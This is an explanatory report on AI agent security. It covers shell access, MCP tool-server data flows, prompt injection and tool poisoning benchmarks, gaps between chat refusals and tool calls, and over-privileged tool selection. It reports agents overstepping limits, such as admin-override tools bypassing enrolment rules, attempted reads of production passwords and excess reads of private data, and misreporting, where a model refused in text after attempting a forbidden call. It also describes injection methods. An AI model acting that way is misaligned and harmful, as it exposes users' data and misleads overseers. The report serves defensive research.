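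Each narrow tool lets an agent make one kind of request, which a developer has written in advance. A shell runs any command the model writes, so the model can make new kinds of request itself. Adding narrow tools to an agent that already has a shell usually lets it do little more, provided the shell can use the same credentials. The number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor guide to what it can reach. Replacing a long list of tools with one shell saves space in the model's context and can greatly increase what the agent can do.

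*TheMCPCompany* (2025) observes that general-purpose agents mostly act through a few general tools, such as a browser, a shell or a Python interpreter. Stein's data are consistent with this. The study classified 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and estimated their use from downloads, which were available for about a quarter of them. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse data, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools for controlling computers and browsers drove the increase. Downloads don't show whether an agent called a tool, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

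*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of what a general tool adds. It lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials, and determines which are possible in 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode.

OpenCode has a Build mode for ordinary work and a Plan mode in which the main agent can't use the normal file-editing tool but still has a shell. Chen and colleagues found that the same 537 outcomes were possible in both modes, because the agent can edit a file with a shell command or hand the job to a helper agent. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

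Asking for approval works differently from removing a tool. Codex could achieve all 599 outcomes alone in its Full Access mode. In the modes that require approval for some actions, it could still achieve 597, but 279 of those, nearly half, needed the consent of the user or of a second model acting as a reviewer. The study measured only which outcomes were possible, not how often an agent would bring them about.

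Once an agent has a shell, the list of tools says little about its limits. They come from the files the shell can open, the network it can use and the credentials it can find. Suppose a coding agent runs in a sandbox, and its developer changes only those settings:

| Files the shell can open | Network | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The project folder | None | It can read and change the project |
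| The project folder | Open | It can also download programs and send the project anywhere |
| The project folder and a file with a cloud key | None | It can read and change the project and read the key, but not use it |
| The project folder and a file with a cloud key | Open | It can do everything the key allows and send the results anywhere |

The key and the network depend on each other, as the database tool and its password did. The table leaves out that an agent in a sandbox without a network can still write a script into the project, which a developer may later run on a computer with network access.

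A browser has similar limits, but they depend on which accounts the user has signed in to rather than on the files and keys. In a browser with no logins, an agent can read public pages and fill in public forms. In the user's everyday browser, it may be able to read their email, place orders and change their passwords.

### Measured data flows in tool servers

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) searched 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers for ones that could help an agent take in text from outside, read private data and then send the data out. All the servers could be installed with a single command. A language model classified each tool from its description, and three people checked the results, leaving 5,666 tools that might be able to perform at least one of these steps. The researchers then ran those tools in Cursor, a coding program, and confirmed 1,062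 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools examined.

| What the tool can do | Confirmed tools | Kind of server where it was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Take in outside text | 487 | Social media (28% of servers) |
| Read private data | 406 | Software development and testing (29%) |
| Send data out | 190 | Communication and email (37%) |

*Some tools appear in more than one row.*

At least one confirmed tool appeared in 370 servers (27%), but only two servers had all three kinds. A complete route of this type therefore nearly always runs through several servers, often from different developers, and none of those developers can see it by examining their own server. The user creates the route by connecting, for instance, a social media server, a file server and an email server to the same agent.

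Some of the tools excluded when the count dropped from 5,666 to 1,062 may not be harmless. About 30% of the servers needed accounts with outside services that the researchers couldn't easily get, and others didn't run reliably. The census probably also undercounts general tools. The researchers found only two tools that could do all three things, one of which runs any command, although 71 of the servers were in the category for executing commands. They tested each tool only for the abilities they had inferred from its description, which may not list everything a command can do.

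In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) searched for dangerous flows inside individual servers. Their program analysed the source code of 15,452 servers without running it. It traced whether a tool's arguments could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command, and whether unchecked outside content could end up in a tool's result. It flagged 549 groups of suspicious flows, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

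Of the 118 paths, 111 led to code execution. In these cases, a tool that looks narrow can act as a general one. One server is described as a text editor and has a command for viewing a file or folder. To list a folder, it inserts the folder's path into a shell command, and its checks don't stop a caller from adding other commands to the path. Someone judging the agent's reach from the tool's description would count only reading and editing text files, but the agent can also run programs.

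The 87 servers are 0.6% of those Hou and colleagues analysed, a figure that isn't directly comparable with the 27% in Zhao and colleagues' census. Hou and colleagues counted coding mistakes that a developer can repair, while Zhao and colleagues counted tools that mostly work as intended, such as one for sending email, and become dangerous only in combination with others.

### Does counting routes overstate the danger?

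Many routes are harmless, and an agent may never use the harmful ones. When an assistant reads a ticket and emails the customer a reply, it uses a route from a source to a sink just as its developer intended. What matters for safety is closer to

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_r p_r h_r$$

where $p_r$ is the probability that the agent misuses route $r$, and $h_r$ is the damage if it does. Simply counting routes gives each one the same weight.

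Both studies of tool servers support this objection. Hou and colleagues rejected 216 of their 549 groups in the first review. In 122 of these, the caller's input didn't control where the request went, and in another 53 the target was effectively fixed. Multiplying Zhao and colleagues' three tool counts gives more than 37 million combinations of a tool that takes in outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends data, but no agent has all those tools.

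Zhao and colleagues also tested ten such combinations. They put an instruction on a page or in an email, had an agent read it during an ordinary task, and checked whether private data arrived at an address they controlled. They tried each combination ten times, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. Nine combinations worked at least once, and the most successful worked eight times. The one that never worked joined a web scraper, a tool for reading work plans and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues think models are less likely to combine tools with so little in common.

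The choice of model mattered even more. With the same tools for fetching pages, reading files and sending email, the attack succeeded in 45 of 60 attempts with DeepSeek R1 and 53 of 75 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It failed in all 75 attempts with GPT-5 and all 75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four models are now old, and the agents ran without asking a person for confirmation, which some real users would require.

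These results also show why it is useful to know an agent's reach separately from the probability that an attack succeeds. All the models had the same tools, and therefore the same reach, but the success rate ranged from zero to about three quarters. A company can change the model behind an agent with a single setting, so the probability may change without anyone reviewing the tools again. Zero successes in 75 attempts also does not prove that an attack is impossible, since a true success rate of up to about 4% would be consistent with that result.

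A new tool can also raise the probability of misuse on existing routes. An assistant that reads only internal files and sends email could leak those files, but a stranger has few ways to trigger the leak. Once the assistant can also read web pages, a stranger can write text that the model will read. The number of routes rises from one to four, because a tool that fetches web pages is both a source and a sink. $p_r$ may also have risen for the original route, from the internal files to email, but the count doesn't reflect this.

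Counting routes can also understate the danger. An agent whose only tool is a shell has one source and one sink, so it has only one route, but that route may connect every file on the computer to every address on the internet. Three routes from a public bus timetable matter less than one from a customer database. Stein similarly points out that a wide range of available actions isn't harmful in itself, but that some actions are harmful alone and others only in combination. A list of which data could go where is therefore more useful than the number of routes.

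Forbidding every possible route would rule out a lot of ordinary work. Schneider and colleagues applied two sets of rules to a catalogue of 32 tools, which gives 992 ordered pairs and 4,960 groups of three. The stricter rules, which allow tools to work together only if they handle data of the same sensitivity, blocked 71% of the pairs and 91% of the groups of three. The looser rules, which mainly stop sensitive data from reaching tools that send it outside, blocked 32% and 47%. These shares depend on how the catalogue's tools are spread across the levels of sensitivity. Under both sets of rules, the policy for sending email was incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue, so an agent could not look up a page in the company wiki and email the answer to a customer.

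## In what sense does one chat agent work in several settings at once?

Looking up a page in the company wiki and emailing a customer are different jobs, with different readers and different rules, even when one agent does both in one conversation. An operating context is a setting in which an agent acts, defined by whose text it reads, whose authority it uses and what it can change. A single request can take an agent through several operating contexts in a minute, and the text it reads in one remains in the model's input in the next.

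### One assistant in four contexts

Suppose Maria gets a second assistant, this one on her work laptop. It chats with her, reads her mail through a read-only token, runs shell commands under her user account, and browses the web in her everyday browser, where she is signed in to several sites.

| Context | Whose text enters | Whose authority the agent uses | What it can change | Can Maria undo it? | Who sees the record |
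|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Maria's and the developer's | Maria's request, with no credential | What Maria believes | She can ask again, but she may already have acted on a wrong answer | Maria and the company that runs the service |
| Mail | Anyone who knows her address | Maria's, for reading only | Nothing in the mailbox | There is nothing to undo, though the text stays in the context window | The mail provider |
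| Shell | Whoever wrote the files and programs on the laptop | Maria's user account and any keys the shell can find | Her files, and any service those keys open | Edits, if she has a backup, but seldom a request to another service | The laptop, if it keeps a command history, and the services contacted |
| Browsing | Site owners and anyone who can post on their pages | Nobody's on public pages, Maria's where she has signed in | Orders, forms, posts and account settings | Some orders, but seldom a submitted form | The sites and her browser history |

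Anthropic points out that a browser agent fills in forms, clicks buttons and downloads files as well as reading pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

Now Maria types, "The parcel carrier has mailed me about its new tracking numbers. Please update my script to accept them." The agent goes through all four contexts:

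1. **Chat.** Maria's request enters the context window and sets the goal.
2. **Mail.** The agent searches her mailbox and reads the carrier's message, which links to a page with the details.
3. **Browsing.** It opens the page and finds that tracking numbers will have 12 digits instead of 10.
4. **Shell.** It opens the script, changes the length check and runs the script on a sample number.

The agent then returns to the chat and tells Maria what it changed. To her this is one small task, but the mail provider checked a token, the carrier's website checked nothing, and the laptop checked only that the command came from her user account.

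Contexts don't correspond one-to-one with tools. If the assistant fetches the carrier's page with a shell command instead of the browser, text written by strangers enters through the shell. The browser covers at least two contexts, since the agent visits the carrier's public page anonymously but acts as Maria on a payroll site where she has signed in.

The definition also leaves open how finely to divide contexts. It is more useful to group text by who could have written it, such as Maria, a colleague or anyone at all, and to separate two contexts only if a careful employer would set different rules for them. A strict reading would instead create a new context for every person who mails Maria. The number of contexts is therefore partly the analyst's choice, but the permissions behind each call are a fact about the system.

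### What the contexts share

The same model works in all four contexts, with a single context window. When the model writes the shell command in step 4, that window contains the carrier's mail and web page as well as Maria's request.

Let $W_0$ be the people whose text is in the context window at the start, and $W_k$ the people who wrote the text that call $k$ returned. The people who can influence call $n$ are then

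$$W_0 \cup W_1 \cup \dots \cup W_{n-1}$$

However, call $n$ has only the authority that its own tool and credential allow, so authority changes from call to call even as text accumulates. In Maria's example, the carrier and anyone who can edit its website have some influence over a command that runs on her laptop with her permissions. The laptop can check which account the command uses, but not whose text led the model to write it.

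Many chat agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the host program adds to later conversations. The people who can influence the agent then include those whose text it read last week. For example, a false statement saved from a web page could affect a shell command in a later conversation where the agent never opens a browser.

An agent can also carry data between contexts. In a test by the security company Okta, an agent carried a login token from a computer's terminal into a Telegram chat, according to IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*.

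### What stays separate

The settings differ in their permissions, as the table shows, and in their logs. The mail provider records that Maria's account opened a message, the carrier's website records a visit, and the laptop records a changed file. None of these records shows that the first two events led to the third. The host program can log the whole sequence if its developer has set it up to do so. The company that runs the model also sees the text that passes through the model. OpenAI has added automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using work in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra.

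People also expect different things in each context. If the assistant suggests a delete command in the chat, Maria can read it, question it or ignore it, but running the same command in the shell deletes her files. Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Expectations about privacy vary too. Maria wants the assistant to use her mail when it answers her, but not to paste it into a form on a website.

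### How text in one context steers an action in another

Because the settings share one context window, a prompt injection in one can affect the others. Natanzi and Tang distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. Jailbreak attempts usually come from the user. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker's text arrives in a web page, an email or a tool result.

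In an example from *SoK*, a coding assistant with web access and a shell looks for a software project to install. An attacker has put an instruction for AI systems into the project's description, and the assistant responds by downloading and running the attacker's program. The attacker has no access of their own to the user's computer, but uses the agent's access to run the program there.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the underlying failure to keep instructions apart from data. Control tokens don't prevent it, because they mark only the boundaries of a tool result. A developer also can't prevent it by training the model to ignore every instruction in a result. The carrier's page may contain the instruction "replace the old ten-digit check", an error message may give the date format to use, and a project's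 description normally lists the commands that install it. An agent that ignored all of these would be useless for Maria's task. The model has to judge which instructions serve her request, and an attacker can write one that appears to serve it.

Misleading text can reach an agent through a third-party page fetched by a legitimate tool, results written by a malicious server, or a tool's description. Security researchers call the last of these "tool poisoning". A tool's description can affect the model even if the model never calls that tool. For example, a weather tool's description could influence how an agent uses its mail tool, even though the weather server has no access to the mailbox.

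Few studies have measured how common poisoned tools are. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 83 randomly chosen MCP servers, or about five. It also cites an experiment with 847 scenarios on five servers, in which agents using MCP were 23% to 41% more susceptible to attack than agents without it.

### MCP Security Bench

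In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how agents respond when one of their servers is malicious. They started with 304 working tools from 25 MCP servers and wrote 65 ordinary tasks for them, such as finding national parks with hiking trails. They then altered copies of the tools to create 405 malicious ones and chose six goals for the attacker, such as changing stored data. They combined these into 2,000 test cases.

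The agents ran real tools in a prepared workspace, which contained invented private data and some documents with planted instructions. After each run, the researchers inspected the workspace to see whether the attacker's goal had come about. The benchmark has 12 types of attack, five of which use a single method:

| Where the attacker's text is | What it does | Average success over ten models |
|---|---|---|
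| The tool's description | Gives the model an extra task | 20.2% |
| The tool's schema | Asks for information the tool doesn't need | 76.5% |
| The tool's result | Poses as a new request from the user | 45.7% |
| The tool's result | Reports a false error, with instructions for getting past it | 39.2% |
| Data that an honest tool retrieves | Gives the model an extra task | 20.0% |

The other seven types combine methods or add decoys, such as a tool named similarly to a real one or described as the best available. Their average success rates ranged from 14.6% to 56.1%, and the average over all 12 types was 40.35%.

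That overall figure weights each type equally, so it depends on which types the researchers included. The schema result also needs careful interpretation, because the unneeded argument in the published example is the name of the language model, which is not very sensitive, and a model that fills in that field may just be following the schema. The 20.0% for retrieved data probably comes from few cases, since every model's score on it is a multiple of five.

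By model, average success ranged from 19.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because an attack also requires the agent to follow instructions and call tools correctly. Llama 3.1 8B supports this in an unflattering way. It completed only 34% of the users' own tasks, so it probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks for the same reason. To take account of this, the benchmark combines both results in one score:

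$$\text{net resilient performance} = \text{share of user tasks completed} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

GPT-5 scored highest, with 0.843 × (1 − 0.372) = 0.530. It completed more user tasks than eight of the other nine models, but attacks on it succeeded less often than average, so more capable models aren't always more vulnerable.

GPT-5's average covers attacks with very different success rates. A tool result made to look like a message from the user succeeded in 0.3% of cases, an instruction in a tool's description in 48.9%, and a request for an unneeded argument in 98.8%. A company's judgment of how safe the model is could therefore depend on where it expects the attacker's text to appear.

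### Newer models and poisoned tools

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a larger test from July 2026, with 18 models in 12 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building host programs. The models included GPT-5.5 and several from Anthropic, and each received the same system prompts and tool definitions. The attack success rate was between 16.6% and 24.1% in five of the frameworks and 4.6% in a sixth, AG2. These rates are lower than the average in MCP Security Bench, but the two tests used different attacks and models, so the difference doesn't establish a trend.

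To show a trend, a study has to run the same attacks on old and new models. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) does this for WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. The paper compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the somewhat older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Two attacks depended only on a malicious tool being present. They always succeeded against the older models and succeeded 94% and 100% of the time against the newer group. Five others depended on misleading wording. Three of these were less effective against the newer models, with the largest drop from 35% to 17%. Of the other two, one stayed at 36% and one never worked on any model. Claude Opus 4.6 completely resisted three of the five.

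A more capable model can detect a suspicious sentence, but there is no such sentence to detect when a tool looks appropriate for the task and its description contains nothing odd. Improvements in the model therefore help mainly against attacks visible in the wording.

### Does refusing in chat carry over to tool calls?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but much of that training and testing concerns written answers. A tool call is also text, but it has different effects. A model that has learned to answer a harmful request with "I can't help with that" may still write a tool call that carries it out.

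In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with one version for plain chat and two for an agent with tools. One agent version used ordinary wording, and the other added pressure or jailbreak-style framing. They used fixed rules rather than another model to judge whether a call was unsafe, for instance because it requested protected data or left out a required approval.

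If $R$ is the set of requests a model refused in chat and $U$ the set that led to an unsafe call with tools, the failure to carry over is

$$\Delta = \frac{|R \cap U|}{|R|}$$

A model can't improve its score by refusing more or less in chat, because only the refused requests count.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools (ordinary wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
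| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's figure was low because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped all five models, though unevenly. Compared with a neutral prompt, they reduced the figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

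Besides making tools available, the tool versions of the requests named particular ones, so some of the gap between the chat and tool versions may come from the wording. The models are small or old by current standards, and the researchers examined the calls the models wrote but didn't run them.

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models. At each step, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, or vector. The average vector for harmful chat requests minus the average for harmless ones gives a direction that researchers associate with refusal:

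$$\hat{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

The refusal signal is stronger the further a new request's vector lies along $\hat{r}$. With tools, the signal was weaker in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. But the weakening only partly explains the unsafe calls. Restoring the signal to its strength in chat eliminated 90% of them in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. Where unsafe calls disappeared, the models had mostly stopped calling tools rather than switched to safer calls.

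Larger models show a similar split. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) asked six models to take forbidden actions, such as retrieving patient records, and gave them tools that could do so. Each model sometimes made the forbidden call and then refused in its final message. Even with safety instructions in the system prompt, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of runs.

The mismatch between refusing in text and attempting forbidden calls was widest for GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged tool use. In 211 of the 266 runs where its final message refused (79.3%), it had already attempted a forbidden call. The equivalent share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%. Anyone who read only GPT-5.2's final messages would have counted all 266 runs as safe. Because the scoring used the last message, some of these refusals may have come after the model saw what the tool returned, which would make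 them late rather than insincere.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls most often, in 80% of runs with a neutral prompt, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But it made no calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. In one example, Claude identified a jailbreak attempt in its reasoning and rejected the role it was asked to play. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The host program blocked those calls.

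Training on written refusals can carry over to tool calls, but not reliably. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small trial that trained models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three combinations of model and training method, the trained model made fewer harmful tool calls and still handled harmless requests normally. Other models lost useful behaviour, and two of them stopped calling tools even for harmless requests.

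### What developers' own tests show

Developers now test these settings separately. The table of contents of one Anthropic system card, a report published with a new model, lists tests of malicious use in Claude Code and in computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. It also lists separate sections for prompt injection tests in coding and computer use.

Prompt injection can succeed much more often in one setting than in another, even against the same model. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success,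 practically every attack would have succeeded within 200 attempts, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others.

Later models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are evidence against a general rule that more capable models are easier to attack, but most of the results come from the models' developers. They also concern hidden instructions, and a tool that simply requests too much information may still receive it.

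An agent can get better at resisting attacks from outsiders without refusing malicious users more often. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 on standard chat evaluations and similarly or better on prompt injection. Yet as a coding and computer-use agent, it refused malicious requests least often of the models tested. It also helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks, so it may refuse less in these settings generally. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the additional safeguards in its products, where the model might behave better. Safeguards can also depend on the setting. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the claude.ai website's system prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better there than through the programming interface with no system prompt.

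### One agent or several?

These test results are a good reason to speak of several operating contexts. A company that knows a model refuses a request in chat, or resists injection while coding, still knows little about what the model will do in a browser. Permissions and expectations also differ between contexts. A reviewer who described Maria's assistant as "a chatbot with tools" would have to assign the same risk level to reading an email and deleting a folder.

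Even so, the same agent can behave differently in different settings. In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Maria's assistant has a single policy, because it uses the same model parameters in all four contexts and only the text in the context window changes. Retraining its behaviour in the shell therefore risks changing its behaviour in chat, as the models that stopped calling tools show.

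The choice of model also seems to matter more than the host program. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a study in which the host program explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, though the low rate for AG2 suggests that a particular host program can still make a difference. Gupta and colleagues found that the internal refusal directions for chat and tool use were similar in three models but had little in common in Llama and Command R, so a single set of parameters can apparently contain partly separate habits.

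It makes sense to list the contexts separately when granting permissions, setting approval rules and planning tests, since an average over all of them could hide a dangerous one. When judging what an attacker's text could do, it is safer to assume one agent, because text from any context can influence a call in any other. In Maria's assistant, a malicious web page could affect her files as well as what the browser can change, a risk we would miss if we treated the four contexts as four independent agents.

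Testing each context separately can miss cases where text that enters in one context steers an action in another. With four contexts, there are 16 combinations of where the text enters and where the action happens, and these tests cover only the four in which both are in the same context. Maria's employer could reduce the number of combinations by having a separate agent read web pages, with its own context window and no shell, but its reports would still be text that strangers had influenced.

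## Do agents use more access than the task needs?

An agent's reach includes calls it may never make. How much access the agent uses depends on the model, which picks the tools and decides when it has enough information. Suppose a user asks the calendar assistant what is scheduled for Friday, and the assistant has both `list_events` and `search_workspace`, which searches the user's calendar, email and files. Either tool would produce the right answer, but `search_workspace` would also put unrelated emails into the context window. Or the assistant could call `list_events` and then read the user's contacts and travel bookings in case they matter.

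Researchers tested for both habits in 2026 and found them in every model they tried, at rates from a few percent to well over half. Temporary errors and vague requests made both much more common. The rates also depend on how strictly the researchers defined what a task needs.

### When a weaker tool would do

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios that each offer an agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager in the company's records. The ordinary tools make the change through the human resources system, with its usual checks and notifications. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory at once.

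Any of the six tools can complete the task alone. Two language models checked this from the descriptions, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful scenarios. An agent therefore never needs a powerful tool, because the ordinary ones are adequate.

The tools are simulated. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The powerful tools always succeed at once. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if it calls a powerful tool while at least one ordinary tool is still untried. If $U_i$ is the set of adequate tools the agent has not yet ruled out at step $i$, and $p(t)$ is the privilege of tool $t$, then choosing tool $h$ is over-privileged when

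$$\exists\, t \in U_i \;\text{ with }\; p(t) < p(h)$$

Of the eleven models tested, Qwen3-8B did worst, at 64.9%, followed by Llama 3.1 8B at 55.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were all under 10%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-397B, which is far larger than Qwen3-8B, reached 33.3%.

Models chose some kinds of over-privileged tools more often than others. Qwen3.5-397B chose them in 46% of scenarios where they skipped a safety check, 42% where they used administrator rights, and 13% where they affected more people or systems than the user had asked about. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern.

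### What errors do

GPT-5.2 used a more powerful tool than it needed in 53 scenarios. It chose that tool first in 5 of them, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In a typical case, Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The first tool it called returned an error message with an instruction to retry. Qwen3-4B instead called `admin_force_entry_tool`, which bypasses the enrolment rules, although a retry would have worked and two other ordinary tools were available.

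In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. They also tested the three smallest models on a version without errors, where Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool selection fell from 56.6% to 8.1% and Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell from 63.4% to 6.1%. For these two models, the benchmark mostly measures how they react to failure rather than a standing preference for powerful tools. Real services rarely fail on every first attempt, so the rates in ordinary use would probably be lower.

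In another respect, the benchmark's measure is too lenient. Once an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, the measure doesn't penalize it for calling a powerful one, even though repeating an earlier call would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues also counted these calls, the share of scenarios in which the agent called a powerful tool rose from 18.0% to 87.3% for Kimi K2.5, from 5.7% to 16.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 1.5% to 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

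Not all of these later calls are clearly mistakes. An employee who had tried three normal procedures might reasonably conclude that the system was down, but a careful one would ask before using an administrator's override. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. As a result, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, and the benchmark gives no credit for stopping.

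Single figures from this benchmark should also be read with some caution. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the second, where it rarely escalated after an error and often called tools that didn't exist. The tool order, serving software and other settings differed between the studies, but the five large models tested in both ranked the same.

### Reading more than the user asked for

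An agent that uses only weak tools can still use too many of them. To measure this, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, wrote 720 requests in eight areas, such as banking, healthcare and smart homes. Each area has six tools that return private data. For each request, the researchers determined the smallest set of tools that its literal words require, and divided the number of tools the agent called by the number in that set:

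$$\text{scope inflation} = \frac{|A_{\text{actual}}|}{|A_{\text{minimal}}|}$$

All seven models had an average ratio above 1, from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A single extra call doubles the ratio for the many requests that need only one tool, and the models averaged only about 0.7 extra calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 called just 80% of the tools it needed, compared with 90% to 98% for the others, so its ratio seems to be low because it called fewer tools of every kind, including ones it needed.

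The wording of the request had the largest effect. Each request had a precise, a moderately precise and a vague version, all with the same minimal set. Precise versions led to almost no extra calls, while vague ones led to 2.7 times as many calls as necessary. When a user wrote "Give me an update on my finances", for example, an agent fetched the checking account balance, which was the whole minimal set. It then fetched the savings balance, recent transactions, bank cards and full account details, which include the user's address and part of their social security number.

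In their extra calls, agents seldom read anything unrelated to the request. About half of these calls were exploratory, meaning that the agent looked at closely related information. In another 21%, the agent anticipated what the user might ask next, and in 20% it tried to make the answer complete.

Long lists of tools can make a model pick the wrong one, as the earlier tests showed. Up to a point, they also lead to more unnecessary calls. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of tools from 4 to 48. The ratio rose to 1.97 at 24 tools and levelled off, reaching only 2.00 at 36. Most of the added tools came from other areas, so a banking agent might also have been able to read somebody's travel bookings, which it had little reason to do.

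Adding related tools had a much larger effect. In a separate test, the researchers gave two models more tools from the same area, with longer and more realistic definitions. The ratio was 3.60 with 10 tools, 4.21 with 15 and 4.17 with 20. These figures are higher partly because the test left out the precise requests, but the ratio again stopped growing, this time after 15 tools.

### A threshold for calling a tool

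Zhang and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of a decision under uncertainty. Suppose an agent estimates that there is a 20% chance that the request for a financial update requires the list of transactions. Call this estimate $\theta$. If the agent calls the tool and didn't need it, it incurs a cost $c^+$. If it skips the tool and did need it, it incurs a cost $c^-$. The expected cost of calling is $(1-\theta)c^+$, and the expected cost of skipping is $\theta c^-$. Calling is better when

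$$\theta c^- > (1-\theta)c^+ \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \theta > \frac{c^+}{c^- + c^+}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the agent should not fetch the transactions. If a missed call is nine times as bad as an unneeded one, the threshold is $1/(9+1) = 0.1$, and the agent should fetch them. An agent with this threshold would call many tools that it judged probably unnecessary.

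The model also gives the expected number of extra calls as $(n-k)s$, where $n$ is the number of tools the agent has, $k$ is the number it needs, and $s$ is the share of unneeded tools that exceed the threshold. For a vague request that needs one of six tools, a ratio of 2.7 means 1.7 extra calls, so about a third of the five unneeded tools exceeded the threshold. A more precise request lowers $s$ because fewer tools seem relevant. Adding unrelated tools raises $n$ but also lowers $s$, which would explain why the ratio levels off.

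The researchers offer this as an interpretation, which they fitted to the results afterwards, and they didn't measure the costs that a model assigns to its mistakes. Some of their other findings are consistent with it. The unneeded tools that agents called had descriptions closer in meaning to the request than those of the unneeded tools they didn't call, and different models tended to choose the same ones. But models could produce both results by matching words in the request to words in the descriptions, without weighing any costs.

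If the interpretation is right, training is a plausible source of the low threshold. When a reward depends only on the finished task, an unneeded look at someone's bank cards doesn't reduce the reward, while a missing fact can eliminate it. $c^+$ is then close to zero, and so is the threshold. The user may weigh these two errors quite differently, since the user loses privacy.

### Skills with more power than necessary

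Agents can also choose a broader skill than the task requires. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 skills and 174 tools for email, online shopping and files, each assigned to one of five levels of privilege. To count unread messages, an agent could use `email-observe`, which can read only folder names, counts and similar data, or `email-manage`, which can also change, send and delete messages in bulk.

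The researchers ran two tests on ten models. In the first, each model read short descriptions of the 20 skills in an area and chose one. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, failing in 35.5% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did worst, failing in 52.7%. In the second, each model received a skill's full document and every tool in the area, then listed the calls it would make. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6% for GPT-5.4.

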